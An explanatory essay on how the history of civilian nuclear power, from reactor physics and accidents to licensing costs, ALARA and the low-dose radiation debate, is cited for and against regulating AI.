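# Civilian nuclear power as a warning about AI: overregulation or overconfidence

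## What happened to nuclear power, and the two lessons drawn from it

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat of splitting atoms. Some thirty countries run them, and they supply about 9% of the world's electricity. The technology spread quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, when many governments expected it to replace coal. It then stalled across most of Europe and North America, and severe accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it one of the most feared technologies. In the debate over regulating artificial intelligence, some people now cite this history as a warning against heavy rules, while others cite it as a warning against trusting an industry's assurances.

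### Heat that does not switch off

A power reactor boils water with heat from its core, which holds thousands of thin metal tubes packed with uranium pellets. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits into two lighter nuclei, called fission products, and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Most of the energy comes from the two fragments flying apart, as the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains, and the surrounding fuel heats up as it slows them down. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away to make steam, which turns a turbine. A nuclear plant is much like a coal plant from the turbine onwards.

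To stop the reaction, operators or automatic systems insert neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. Fission nearly stops within seconds, but the core keeps producing heat because the fission products are radioactive and the rods can't stop their decay. The US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) puts this decay heat at about 7% of the energy from an average fission. Right after shutdown, decay heat is usually 6 to 7% of the reactor's full power, by Touran's figures, and it drops below 1% within a day.

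Those percentages amount to a lot of heat. A reactor that sends 1,000 megawatts to the grid makes roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so at the moment of shutdown it still produces about 200 megawatts, and a day later perhaps 30. Thirty megawatts will boil away about a thousand tonnes of water a day. Operators have to keep replacing or cooling that water, which in most existing plants requires electric pumps. If the pumps lose power, the reactor gets hotter even though it has been shut down.

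If cooling fails for long enough, the water level falls and uncovers the fuel. The metal tubes holding the fuel react with steam and produce hydrogen, which can explode, and eventually the fuel melts. Core damage means overheating that destroys or melts the fuel, whether or not any radiation escapes. In simulations of the first reactor to fail at Fukushima, core damage began only four to five hours after the tsunami.

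Whether radiation escapes depends largely on the containment, a sealed shell of steel or thick reinforced concrete, often both, around the reactor. It is designed to hold in the steam and radioactive material that a broken pipe or melting core would release. A reactor can therefore melt, and its owner can lose the entire investment, with very little harm to anyone off the site. All three of the famous accidents damaged the core, but they released vastly different amounts of radioactive material.

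On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and misread instruments let cooling water drain from Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation reached the public.

On 26 April 1986, Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, surged in power during a test, exploded and burned for days. It had no Western-style containment. Fallout spread over much of Europe, and the Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat and the surrounding district.

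On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Three reactors had shut down as designed, but without cooling their cores melted over the next few days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings, radioactive material escaped, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

### The boom, the plateau and China

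Reactors first supplied electricity to the public in the mid-1950s, but the early ones were small. Orders boomed in the 1960s and early 1970s, but reactors take years to build, so the boom in output came later. *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, dates the rapid growth in output to the 1970s and 1980s. Output then grew more slowly until 2006, slipped for five years, fell sharply in 2011 and 2012 after Fukushima, and has climbed since.

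The American slump in reactor orders began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though the accident may have deepened it. Utilities placed their last order of the era in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. About thirty years passed before anyone ordered another that was completed. That order produced Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, which started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The World Nuclear Association lists them among the projects with significant overruns and cost increases.

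A good source for the world figures is the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey by analysts who take a dim view of the industry. The anti-nuclear campaigner Jim Green (2026), in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, sets out the numbers from its 2026 edition:

| | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world electricity | 17.5% (1996) | 8.8% (2025) |
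| Reactors operating | 438 (2002) | 411 (July 2026) |
| Reactors under construction | 234 (1979) | 73 (July 2026) |

Green is a campaigner, but the figures mostly match the other side's. The World Nuclear Association gives nearly the same shares, around 17% in the mid-1990s and 9% now. Its page *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide* counts 101 reactors started and 111 retired over the past twenty years. It also puts the operating fleet at about 440 reactors, compared with 411 in the table. Nearly all of that difference is explained by the 30 additional reactors that Green lists as in long-term outage, 18 of them in Japan. Counts can also differ because governments report their own data to the International Atomic Energy Agency's database, sometimes late, according to the German reactor-safety organisation GRS.

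Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity halved because total consumption grew while nuclear output hardly did. Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, by the World Nuclear Association's count. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) By Green's figures, output in 2025 was only 40 terawatt-hours higher than in 2006, a rise of about 1.5% in nineteen years. "Plateau" therefore describes the global trend better than "decline".

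Outside China, though, nuclear output fell 14% between 2006 and 2025, according to Green. China began late and is now building 37 of the 73 reactors under construction. Counts of the reactors begun in 2025 range from ten to twelve, but Green, the World Nuclear Association and the International Energy Agency (IEA) all place nine of them in China. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of the reactors begun over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. On 31 July 2026 China's State Council approved eight more reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026).

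The United States still generates the most nuclear electricity, 826 terawatt-hours in 2025 against China's 485, according to Power Magazine's *Chinese Government Approves Eight New Nuclear Units as Major Reactor Buildout Continues*. But its reactors are old, with an average age of 44.7 years according to Green. China has tripled its output in ten years and aims for 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, though the IEA expects about 100.

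China missed its nuclear capacity targets of 58 gigawatts for 2020 and 70 for 2025. *الصين*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, attributes the shortfall partly to a freeze on approvals that lasted several years after Fukushima and partly to supply-chain trouble after the pandemic. The accident in Japan thus slowed construction even in a country with no independent courts or elections to carry public anger into policy. China is therefore not quite a control group for nuclear power without the effects of public fear, though it differs in having started again after the freeze.

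The reasons the West stopped building nuclear plants are disputed. Proposed explanations include regulation, lost construction skills, interest rates, weak demand and competition from cheaper energy sources.

### The agency that did both jobs

After the Second World War, the US Congress gave control of atomic energy to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the country's first nuclear regulator. A 1954 law made the agency responsible both for encouraging private companies to build reactors and for licensing those reactors and policing their safety.

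By the early 1970s many people thought that one body could not honestly both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress broke up the AEC, and in January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, with no duty to promote nuclear power. The promotional and research work went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy two years later. *Nuclear-Powered AI*, a commentary on the legal site Just Security, describes the AEC's double role as a conflict of interest widely seen as disqualifying, and names it as the reason Congress created the NRC.

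The same commentary argues that the United States may be about to undo the split. President Trump's executive orders of 2025 and 2026 move significant licensing authority from the NRC to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power and would now also approve some new reactors. The Just Security piece argues against deregulation, and defenders of the orders reply that the risks are manageable and that slow licensing would hand the lead to China. Still, it is hard to deny that the orders partly reunite promotion and regulation in one agency.

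### Three terms

Arguments about nuclear power lean on a few technical terms, and a good deal of confusion comes from using them loosely.

Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it could be built at once, with no interest during construction. Analysts use it to compare plants financed at different rates. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion and its owner borrows the money evenly over the construction period at 7% interest. If construction takes five years, the owner owes about $6 billion on opening day. If it takes twelve, the debt is nearly $8 billion. Delay also raises the overnight cost, since idle crews still draw wages, but much of the added cost is interest, which the overnight figure leaves out. Anyone estimating how regulation affected the cost of reactors therefore has to specify whether that cost includes interest.

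Engineers measure accident rates per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. At a rate of one core-damage accident in every 10,000 reactor-years, the risk to people living near a single plant is remote. But a world with 411 reactors would average one such accident every 24 years or so, because together they accumulate 10,000 reactor-years in that time.

The linear no-threshold model, or LNT, assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. A commonly used estimate is that the risk of fatal cancer rises by about 5 percentage points per sievert, a unit of dose weighted for biological harm. If a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year, the model predicts 50 deaths (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05). It also predicts 50 deaths if a thousand people each receive a full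 sievert.

Nobody can check the first prediction by counting deaths, because well over 100,000 of those million people will die of cancer anyway, and 50 more would be too few to detect. The choice of model therefore largely determines how many deaths one attributes to an accident that spread a low dose over a continent. It also gives regulators a reason to keep pressing for lower doses when doses are already low.

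### The two lessons

Accelerationists believe that companies should develop AI fast and that most AI safety regulation does more harm than good. The lesson they draw from nuclear power is that regulation and public fear made a safe, clean source of energy too expensive to compete, and that strict rules could do the same to AI.

Safety advocates argue that AI developers need binding outside checks because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In their account, the nuclear industry and its official backers assured the public that severe accidents were almost impossible, but then Chernobyl and Fukushima happened. They conclude that nobody should accept similar assurances from AI developers without an independent way to test them.

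Both lessons could be true. A regulator can spend years on paperwork that doesn't make a reactor safer and still miss the hazard that eventually destroys it. Someone who accepted both lessons would want different rules, rather than simply more or fewer of them.

In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought nuclear power and AI together in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In a reply that month, the economist John Quiggin singled out the manifesto's enthusiasm for nuclear fission and its rejection of the precautionary principle, which he reads as requiring innovators to show in advance that an innovation will do no harm. Quiggin thought the case for fission had made sense in the 1990s but had since been overtaken by cheap solar power. He was unconvinced by apocalyptic scenarios about AI, but he had seen no clearly convincing argument that ruled them out, so he preferred to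 slow development down. Much of the dispute over the nuclear precedent is about this burden of proof and what is lost by placing it on innovators.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons concern arms races, treaties and whether rival states can inspect one another. The price of a power station and the frequency of meltdowns have little bearing on those questions.

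## The argument that nuclear power warns against regulating AI

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. People had already written to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, to say that companies should not be releasing such systems at all. Aaronson replied in *Should GPT exist?* that he wanted language models to stay, and he gave nuclear power as one of his examples.

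He wrote that activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were right to fight nuclear power. They could point to meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of weapons, and they assumed nuclear executives would say anything to defend their business. In his account, they burdened the industry with bureaucracy and drove up its costs, because they took a competitive price as proof that a reactor still wasn't safe enough. The world burned more fossil fuel as a result, and he concluded that the activists were destroying the human future they thought they were saving.

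Aaronson then added, half-jokingly, that there could be "another twist in the story": if global warming turned out to be the only thing holding off an ice age, the activists would have saved civilisation after all. He uses this possibility to explain why he won't endorse anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether hopeful or terrifying. His lesson is more about certainty than regulation, and it counts equally against accelerationists who are sure that AI will go well. One reader commented that the activists probably expected oil to run out soon anyway, so they couldn't have foreseen their campaign's effect on the climate. That may excuse them, but it also supports Aaronson's point that confident people can badly misjudge a technology. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed with him about nuclear power but replied that the lesson doesn't hold for a technology that could kill everyone.

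Andreessen (2023) shows no such hesitation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, to which Quiggin replied eight months later. He calls fission a "silver bullet" for nearly unlimited energy without carbon emissions. He describes Project Independence, President Nixon's 1973 energy plan, as a call for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and says that Americans could build them now "anytime we decide we want to". He blames their absence on bad ideas that "effectively outlawed fission". He thinks the stakes with AI are at least as high, because slowing it down will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The manifesto has a reading list of "patron saints" instead of citations, so it is better evidence of what accelerationists believe than of what happened to nuclear power.

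Others have cited the same history when supporting particular policies. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, blames oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear energy. It claims that the resulting slowdown led to millions of early deaths from air pollution and warns that exaggerated fear of AI could do similar damage. It also supports a White House proposal that would stop American states from passing a patchwork of AI laws.

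### The five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Assembled from what they do say, it looks like this:

1. Society lost a great deal when nuclear power stalled, mainly because power companies burned coal and gas instead.
2. Regulation raised the cost of reactors, and the higher cost caused the stall.
3. The added rules made reactors only slightly safer.
4. Governments adopted those rules because people feared nuclear power much more than the danger warranted.
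5. Strict rules for AI would repeat the pattern, with large losses and little gain in safety.

The first four premises are factual claims about nuclear power, but none can be settled by looking up a number. Estimating what society lost requires deciding how many reactors utilities would otherwise have built and which power stations those reactors would have replaced. The premise about cost contains two claims, since regulation could have made reactors more expensive without being the main reason utilities stopped ordering them. Studies also differ on how much of the cost increase was due to regulation. Judging whether the rules improved safety requires estimating how many accidents would have happened without them. Whether the public's fear was exaggerated depends partly on the standard used, because research on fear suggests that people care about more than the expected number of deaths.

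Only the fifth premise is about AI. It is a prediction, and data about reactors cannot establish it. Someone could accept everything Aaronson says about nuclear power and still support strict AI rules because they think AI could do far more damage than a reactor or that AI rules would work differently.

The argument could also hold without the premise about fear, since a useless and expensive rule is bad even if the people who asked for it had good reason to be afraid. But that premise is why accelerationists expect the same thing to happen with AI. AI companies would have little reason to worry if American reactors became expensive because of some peculiarity in how utilities recovered their costs, but much more if the underlying cause was dread of an unfamiliar technology.

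The proponents disagree about where the fear came from. Aaronson blames sincere activists, and the DeepLearning.AI article blames oil companies protecting their market. Techdirt's *New Year’s Message*, a reply to Andreessen from a pro-innovation technology blog, blames the nuclear industry. It argues that careless early deployment led to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which then led to excessive caution. On this view, AI companies can avoid harsh rules by avoiding disasters. A commenter answered that the rules that made American plants slow and expensive date from about 1970, well before either accident. If so, the accidents can't explain how the trouble began, though they could still have made it worse.

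### Data centres and the German Greens

By 2026 much of the argument had moved from chatbots to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. In May the columnist James Meigs, in *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, compared the Americans fighting these buildings to the West German Greens of the late twentieth century. He cites the energy analyst Robert Bryce, who counted more than 70 communities that moved to restrict or reject data centres in the first four months of the year.

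Meigs says that Germany's Greens raised specific worries about meltdowns and waste, which engineers could answer with facts, but also drew on a vaguer unease about technology and capitalism. Germany began phasing out its 19 reactors in 2002 and closed the last in 2023, and he blames the phase-out for high energy prices and a struggling economy. He sees the same mixture in the campaign against data centres, which combines reasonable concerns about water and electricity with hatred of big technology companies and fear for jobs.

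Michael Lind (2026), in *In defense of data centers*, cites a Gallup survey from the same month on why people opposed a data centre in their own area. Half mentioned effects on resources, chiefly water and electricity, while 20% mentioned higher costs, 16% pollution and 12% the loss of jobs to AI. Only 4% said they were scared of AI or didn't trust it.

Meigs could answer that the reasons people gave the pollster leave out deeper ones. Lind has some evidence for that suspicion. Among Democrats, 56% strongly opposed data-centre construction, compared with 39% of Republicans, although most of the building takes place in areas that lean Republican. He regards the organised movement as an old anti-growth coalition with a new target. Still, a town that refuses a data centre to protect its water supply is not regulating AI safety, and if so few local opponents mention fear of AI, their campaigns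 are weak evidence that such fear is about to produce bad AI laws.

Another objection, from a reader of Meigs's column, is that Germany destroyed something already built and working well, while American towns are blocking something whose consequences nobody yet knows. This seems right, up to a point. German officials could consult decades of operating records before they closed the plants. A data centre is a familiar kind of building, but the AI systems that companies will run in it have no comparable record.

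Conservative and free-market commentators often make this comparison. Watts Up With That?'s *The Anti-Nuclear Playbook Comes for Data Centers* (2026), published on a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, describes the campaigns against nuclear power and data centres as driven by fear. Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* makes the comparison in its headline. Duggan Flanakin (2026), in *American Nuclear Runs Through Anti-Nuke, Anti-AI Roadblocks*, treats the two movements as obstacles to the same nuclear revival. This view is plausible because AI companies now buy nuclear electricity. Meigs notes that Microsoft is involved in a plan to reopen Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted.

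A separate dispute concerns the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which opposed weapons rather than civilian power. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* recommends the movement to critics of AI as a model, while *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) attacks it.

### Where the precautionary principle came from

Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and he calls this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

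This is wrong about the principle's origin. The English phrase translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which legal historians usually trace to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, especially on air pollution. Older law let officials act against a danger only once they could show that it existed. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which covers emissions from factories and other industrial sites, required operators to take precautions before anyone had proved a specific danger. In the 1980s West German governments relied on the principle in fighting acid rain, which many Germans believed was killing their forests, and it entered international agreements on pollution in the North Sea. Its best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific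 certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Nuclear power is part of the story, but that doesn't help Andreessen much, because West German law required precaution while still allowing reactors to be built. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 already made a reactor licence conditional on taking whatever precautions against damage the current state of science and technology required. It also named the promotion of nuclear energy as one of its purposes. When opponents of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar went to court, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the licensing law in 1978. It held that citizens had to accept the small risk that remained after operators had taken the required precautions.

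The American dates also fit Andreessen's argument poorly. Reactor orders in the United States had stopped by the end of 1978, before the precautionary principle had spread much beyond West Germany, and Congress has never adopted it as a general rule of law. Andreessen might mean only that excessive caution held nuclear power back, whatever anyone called it. That opinion is defensible, but it repeats the premise that fear was exaggerated and needs the same evidence. The Rio wording is also much milder than the principle he attacks, since it calls only for cost-effective measures and doesn't require anyone to prove that a technology is harmless.

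### What the argument is against

People who cite nuclear power in debates about AI may be opposing all AI rules, opposing bans, or opposing rules whose drawbacks nobody has weighed. They often shift between these positions, which need different supporting arguments.

Andreessen comes closest to opposing all rules. His list of names for the "demoralization campaign" against technology includes "risk management" and "trust and safety", which cover most of what any AI rule would require. Nuclear history is at most evidence that some regulators did their job badly. No Western country has let private companies run power reactors without a licence, so the history can't show that a technology does better with no rules.

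Aaronson was arguing against a ban. He was addressing people who wanted companies to shut down language models or withdraw them from public use, and he argued that they should wait until the harm was more than hypothetical. His nuclear example doesn't quite fit that purpose, because the US government never banned reactors, and he describes a slow build-up of procedure and cost. Germany's phase-out is a much closer precedent for a ban, and Meigs, who uses it, leaves room for milder measures. He accepts that AI carries risks that need serious study and favours "light-touch regulations" to manage the effects of data centres. He also says that society can manage AI's risks much as the nuclear industry solved its safety problems, but governments supervised that industry closely while it solved them, so it is an odd model for light regulation.

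Jason Crawford worries that AI will be regulated without weighing the downsides. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he argues that safety is one of the achievements of progress and tells fellow enthusiasts to stop treating it as the enemy. But he fears an agency that must review every AI system and demand proof of safety before approving it, which "could end up like nuclear, where nothing gets approved and progress stalls for decades". He prefers the American approach to self-driving cars, in which companies have deployed the technology gradually.

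A reply in the essay's comments, evidently by Crawford, praises containment structures and similar engineering, and credits them in part for the absence of casualties at Three Mile Island. It condemns a system of review and approval that gave officials no incentive to balance costs against benefits. Officials take the blame if they approve a reactor that later melts down, but they seldom hear from people who breathed coal smoke during a five-year delay of a sound one. However, American licensing rules required containment, so engineering and regulation are less separate than the comment suggests.

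Crawford needs to show the least about the history of nuclear power, only that some rules cost more than they were worth and that the approval system had no way to detect this. A safety advocate could agree with both points and still want binding outside checks on AI developers.

Weighing costs does not automatically lead to lighter rules, either. Aaronson says he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% chance of it would mean about 160 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. A regulator who believed the risk was anywhere near that size, and who could reduce it by a tenth, could justify some extremely expensive rules on cost-benefit grounds. The dispute would then be about the size of the risk, and nuclear power offers little guidance on that.

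### The complaint that it has become a reflex

Critics of AI now hear the comparison so often that some consider it a reflex. Compact's *The AI apocalypse is already here* complains that libertarian-leaning writers dismiss opponents of humanlike AI as Luddites with the "same energy" as the people who shut down nuclear plants. Some people who are friendlier to technology complain that speakers on podcasts and in casual discussions of AI policy treat the history as settled. These speakers say that regulation killed nuclear power and that AI must not go the same way, and then move on.

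Defenders of the comparison reply that people who have worked on nuclear policy rarely call regulation the only cause. They say it played a very large part, so the short version of the argument is simplified but basically correct. They think Western countries would need regulatory reform to build reactors at scale again, along with rebuilt supply chains, lasting political support and electricity markets that pay for reliable clean power.

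One critic granted much of this and then described what a literal repeat would involve. Governments would keep changing the rules while companies were training their models, forcing them to abandon large training runs halfway through. AI would end up too expensive to compete with human workers, and repealing the rules wouldn't revive the industry, because the people who knew how to build language models cheaply would have left. This scenario is hard to believe, because a model takes months to train, whereas a reactor can take a decade to build, which leaves much less time for the rules to change partway through. The critic thought medicine offered better examples of regulation holding back progress, such as the obstacles to trials that infect volunteers so that researchers can test a vaccine sooner.

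## How safety rules can raise the cost of a reactor

Safety rules raise the cost of a reactor directly when they require more equipment or materials, such as a spare pump or a thicker concrete wall. People who blame regulation for the price of nuclear power are more concerned with indirect costs, such as redoing work and paying interest on a plant that isn't yet selling electricity.

### New rules for a half-built plant

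Suppose a regulator decides, after new research on earthquakes, that certain pipes need stronger supports. If construction hasn't started, engineers redraw the supports and the owner buys some extra steel. If the plant is half built, crews have to remove the old supports. The new ones are heavier, so engineers must check that the wall can carry them, and if it can't, crews have to strengthen concrete that has already set. The new supports may also take up space meant for cables, which then have to be rerouted. The owner keeps paying welders and electricians while the designers revise the plans, and inspectors then have to approve the same pipes a second time.

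Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, called this "regulatory turbulence" in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), a defence of nuclear power for general readers. He thought new rules disrupted plants under construction much more than plants that existed only as designs. American utilities were very vulnerable to such changes because they often started building before the design was complete. Most of their plants also had unique designs, so engineers had to work out each change separately at each site.

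A backfit is a design change that a regulator requires of a plant already licensed, under construction or in operation. Some backfits fix serious problems. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, partly because the cables for backup equipment ran close to those for the primary equipment. The NRC later made operating plants separate or shield such cables, which is awkward to do in a finished building. A ban on backfits would have left in place a weakness that the designers had missed.

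### What makes a valve nuclear-grade

A valve in a reactor's cooling system can be physically identical to one in an oil refinery and still cost far more. Since 1970, American rules have required a quality-assurance programme for every reactor part that matters to safety. The manufacturer has to trace the metal to a particular batch, show that the welder was qualified and keep the inspection records, and the buyer has to audit the manufacturer. Few manufacturers find this worthwhile for a customer who orders a handful of valves every few years, so fewer suppliers compete for the order. An owner who wants to use an ordinary commercial valve instead must test and analyse it to show that it will work.

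Some of this is justified, because an emergency valve may sit idle for thirty years and then have to open at once in hot steam, so ordinary use may not reveal a defect. But the system can also halt work over fairly small discrepancies. In 2012, NRC inspectors at Vogtle found that reinforcing steel in the foundation of Unit 3 didn't match the approved design. The owner had to get its licence amended, and crews poured the concrete in March 2013, months late. It's hard to say whether to blame that delay on regulation or on builders who departed from a design they had agreed to follow.

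### The price of waiting

All of these delays cost interest. Take a plant whose owner spends the overnight cost, C, in equal instalments at the end of each of n years, and borrows all of it at 8%. The first instalment gathers interest for n − 1 years and the last gathers none, so on opening day the owner owes:

(C ÷ n) × (1 + 1.08 + 1.08² + … + 1.08ⁿ⁻¹) = (C ÷ n) × (1.08ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.08

| Construction time | Added to overnight cost | Total for a $5 billion plant |
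|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17% | $5.9 billion |
| 10 years | 45% | $7.2 billion |
| 15 years | 81% | $9.1 billion |

The fifteen-year plant costs about $3.2 billion more than the five-year one, although it contains the same concrete and steel. The size of the gap depends heavily on the interest rate. At 4%, interest over fifteen years of construction would add only 33% to the construction cost, which is one reason reactors look cheaper in countries where the state lends the money.

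A delay also costs more the later it happens, because the owner has borrowed more. A year lost before construction starts adds little interest. If the five-year plant is complete and its owner is waiting for permission to run it, each further year adds about $470 million, or $1.3 million a day.

Until 1989 an American utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to operate it. This was a bad arrangement because opponents could challenge the reactor's safety again when the utility's debt was near its peak. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never sold power commercially. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required workable emergency plans, and the county government refused to take part in one for Shoreham. By the time the NRC granted the plant a full-power licence in 1989, its owner had agreed with the state to close it.

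Since then, companies have been able to get a single combined licence before building. Vogtle 3 and 4 had one and still opened years late, so removing the second licence doesn't by itself keep a project on schedule.

### The regulatory ratchet

Cohen compared the regulator to a ratchet wrench that only tightens, because it added new requirements but never loosened old ones. If it had loosened them as often as it added them, these costs might have evened out over time. The government had written its early requirements with hardly any operating experience, and he said it kept them even when experience showed that they were stricter than necessary.

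By his figures, new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. These numbers are evidence that plants grew, but they don't show whether the additions made them safer. A safety advocate could argue that the early plants had too little of these materials.

In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), Jack Devanney, an engineer with a background in shipping, blames much of the ratchet on ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose carries some risk, so regulators have no dose at which to stop requiring reductions. Only the word "reasonably" limits them, and Devanney thinks that in practice it comes to mean whatever the plant can afford.

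Suppose coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and a reactor could produce power for $40. The owner can then afford another $20 of safety measures, so the regulator considers them reasonable. If a builder finds a way to save $10, the owner can afford $30 of safety measures. On this theory, nuclear power can never undercut its competitors, because required safety spending absorbs any cost advantage.

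This argument doesn't easily explain the past twenty years. Cheap shale gas pushed American electricity prices down after about 2008, and several reactors closed because they could no longer compete. If regulators had been matching their requirements to what owners could afford, they should have relaxed them. Devanney's defenders can reply that requirements work like a ratchet, rising when coal is expensive and staying up when gas is cheap. That fits the facts better, but it means that what owners can afford explains only the increases.

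### Does "reasonably" restrain anyone?

The law doesn't define "reasonable" in the way Devanney describes. The NRC's regulations compare the cost of an improvement with its benefits to health and society, and the owner's profits don't come into it. For releases from power reactors, the commission even set a price in 1975. Owners had to add equipment that reduced the dose to people nearby if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is a hundredth of a sievert received by one person, or the same total shared among several.)

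In its general cost-benefit work, the NRC now values each person-rem of radiation dose avoided at roughly $5,200, or $520,000 per person-sievert. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that is about $10 million per death prevented, in line with the figures other American agencies use. A $2 million filter that would prevent one person-sievert over the life of the plant costs nearly four times the value of its benefit, so it fails the test however profitable the plant is.

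The NRC applies a similar test to backfits. Under a rule it adopted in 1985 and revised in 1988, it may order one only if the change substantially increases protection and the benefit justifies the cost. The rule has large exceptions, since the NRC ignores cost when it judges that a change is needed for "adequate protection" or to bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements. After Fukushima, it used the adequate-protection exception to order plants to prepare portable equipment for keeping fuel cool in a long power failure.

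But the rule does sometimes stop new requirements. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff also wanted to require filtered vents at about thirty older reactors, which would let operators release pressure from the containment while trapping much of the radioactive material. The commissioners declined to order the filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea because the estimated benefits were too small to justify the cost. This is good evidence that safety requirements don't always ratchet up, but it is little evidence about the 1970s. Under an earlier version of the rule, a change had to provide "substantial, additional protection" but didn't have to be weighed against its cost, and the NRC adopted the stricter test after utilities had ordered every reactor in the existing fleet except Vogtle 3 and 4.

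The legal dose limits haven't tightened much either. Around 1990, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, cut its recommended limit for workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year, but the NRC kept its limit at 50. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to prepare a lower limit, and in 2016 the agency abandoned a wider revision of its radiation rules. Many commenters had doubted that the revision's safety benefits were worth the cost.

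ALARA is harder to assess, because its effect depends on the habits of plant managers and inspectors. When the NRC rejected petitions against the principle in 2021, it said that owners had to take only reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. Five years later, in a proposal to abolish ALARA, the agency gave an account much closer to Devanney's. It wrote that owners had come to be expected to use any available means of reducing doses, whether or not it was reasonable. Companies differed widely in how much they would spend to avoid a given dose, and they generally spent well above the NRC's own value.

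This is an important concession from the regulator, but there are two reasons for caution. The NRC made it in response to an executive order that had already told it to reconsider ALARA. Companies also have their own reasons to reduce doses. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* points out that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive because managers must restrict access and carry out more surveys, so some of the spending above the official value probably pays for itself.

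### The dispute over small doses

If radiation did no harm below some known dose, a regulator could set the limit there and ALARA would have no purpose. Much of the best direct evidence comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on its 309,932 workers, 28,089 of whom had died of solid cancers, meaning cancers other than those of the blood and lymph. Death rates from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. (For the penetrating radiation in this study, a gray is about the same as a sievert.)

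Hardly any workers in the study received close to a whole gray. A typical worker accumulated about 0.02 gray, which at that rate raises the risk of dying from solid cancer by about 1%. Roughly one American in five dies of such a cancer, so the worker's chance rises from 20% to about 20.2%.

The study is awkward for critics of LNT. Among workers with total doses below 0.1 gray, the estimated increase in risk per unit of dose was about twice as large as in the whole group, though much less certain. Richardson and colleagues also found no sign that radiation was less dangerous per unit of dose when absorbed over years, as it was by these workers. Critics often argue that slow exposure gives the body time to repair damage. However, the researchers had no individual smoking records, and an effect of 1% is small enough that differences in smoking might produce it. They checked for this by leaving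 out lung cancer, which made little difference. At the very lowest doses, the estimates are too uncertain to confirm either harm or a safe threshold.

Critics of LNT say that regulators treat a convenient assumption as an observed fact. They cite DNA repair, populations exposed to high natural radiation that show no clear excess of cancer, and the model's history. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese argues that an influential American scientific panel adopted the model in 1956 without properly considering the contrary evidence. Some critics also believe that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis.

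Cohen produced some of the critics' most striking evidence when he compared American counties and found less lung cancer where homes contained more radon, a natural radioactive gas. But Jerome Puskin, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, later found the same pattern for other cancers caused by smoking and not for cancers unrelated to it, probably because people in high-radon counties smoked less. Studies that compared individual lung-cancer patients with healthy people found that risk rose with radon exposure.

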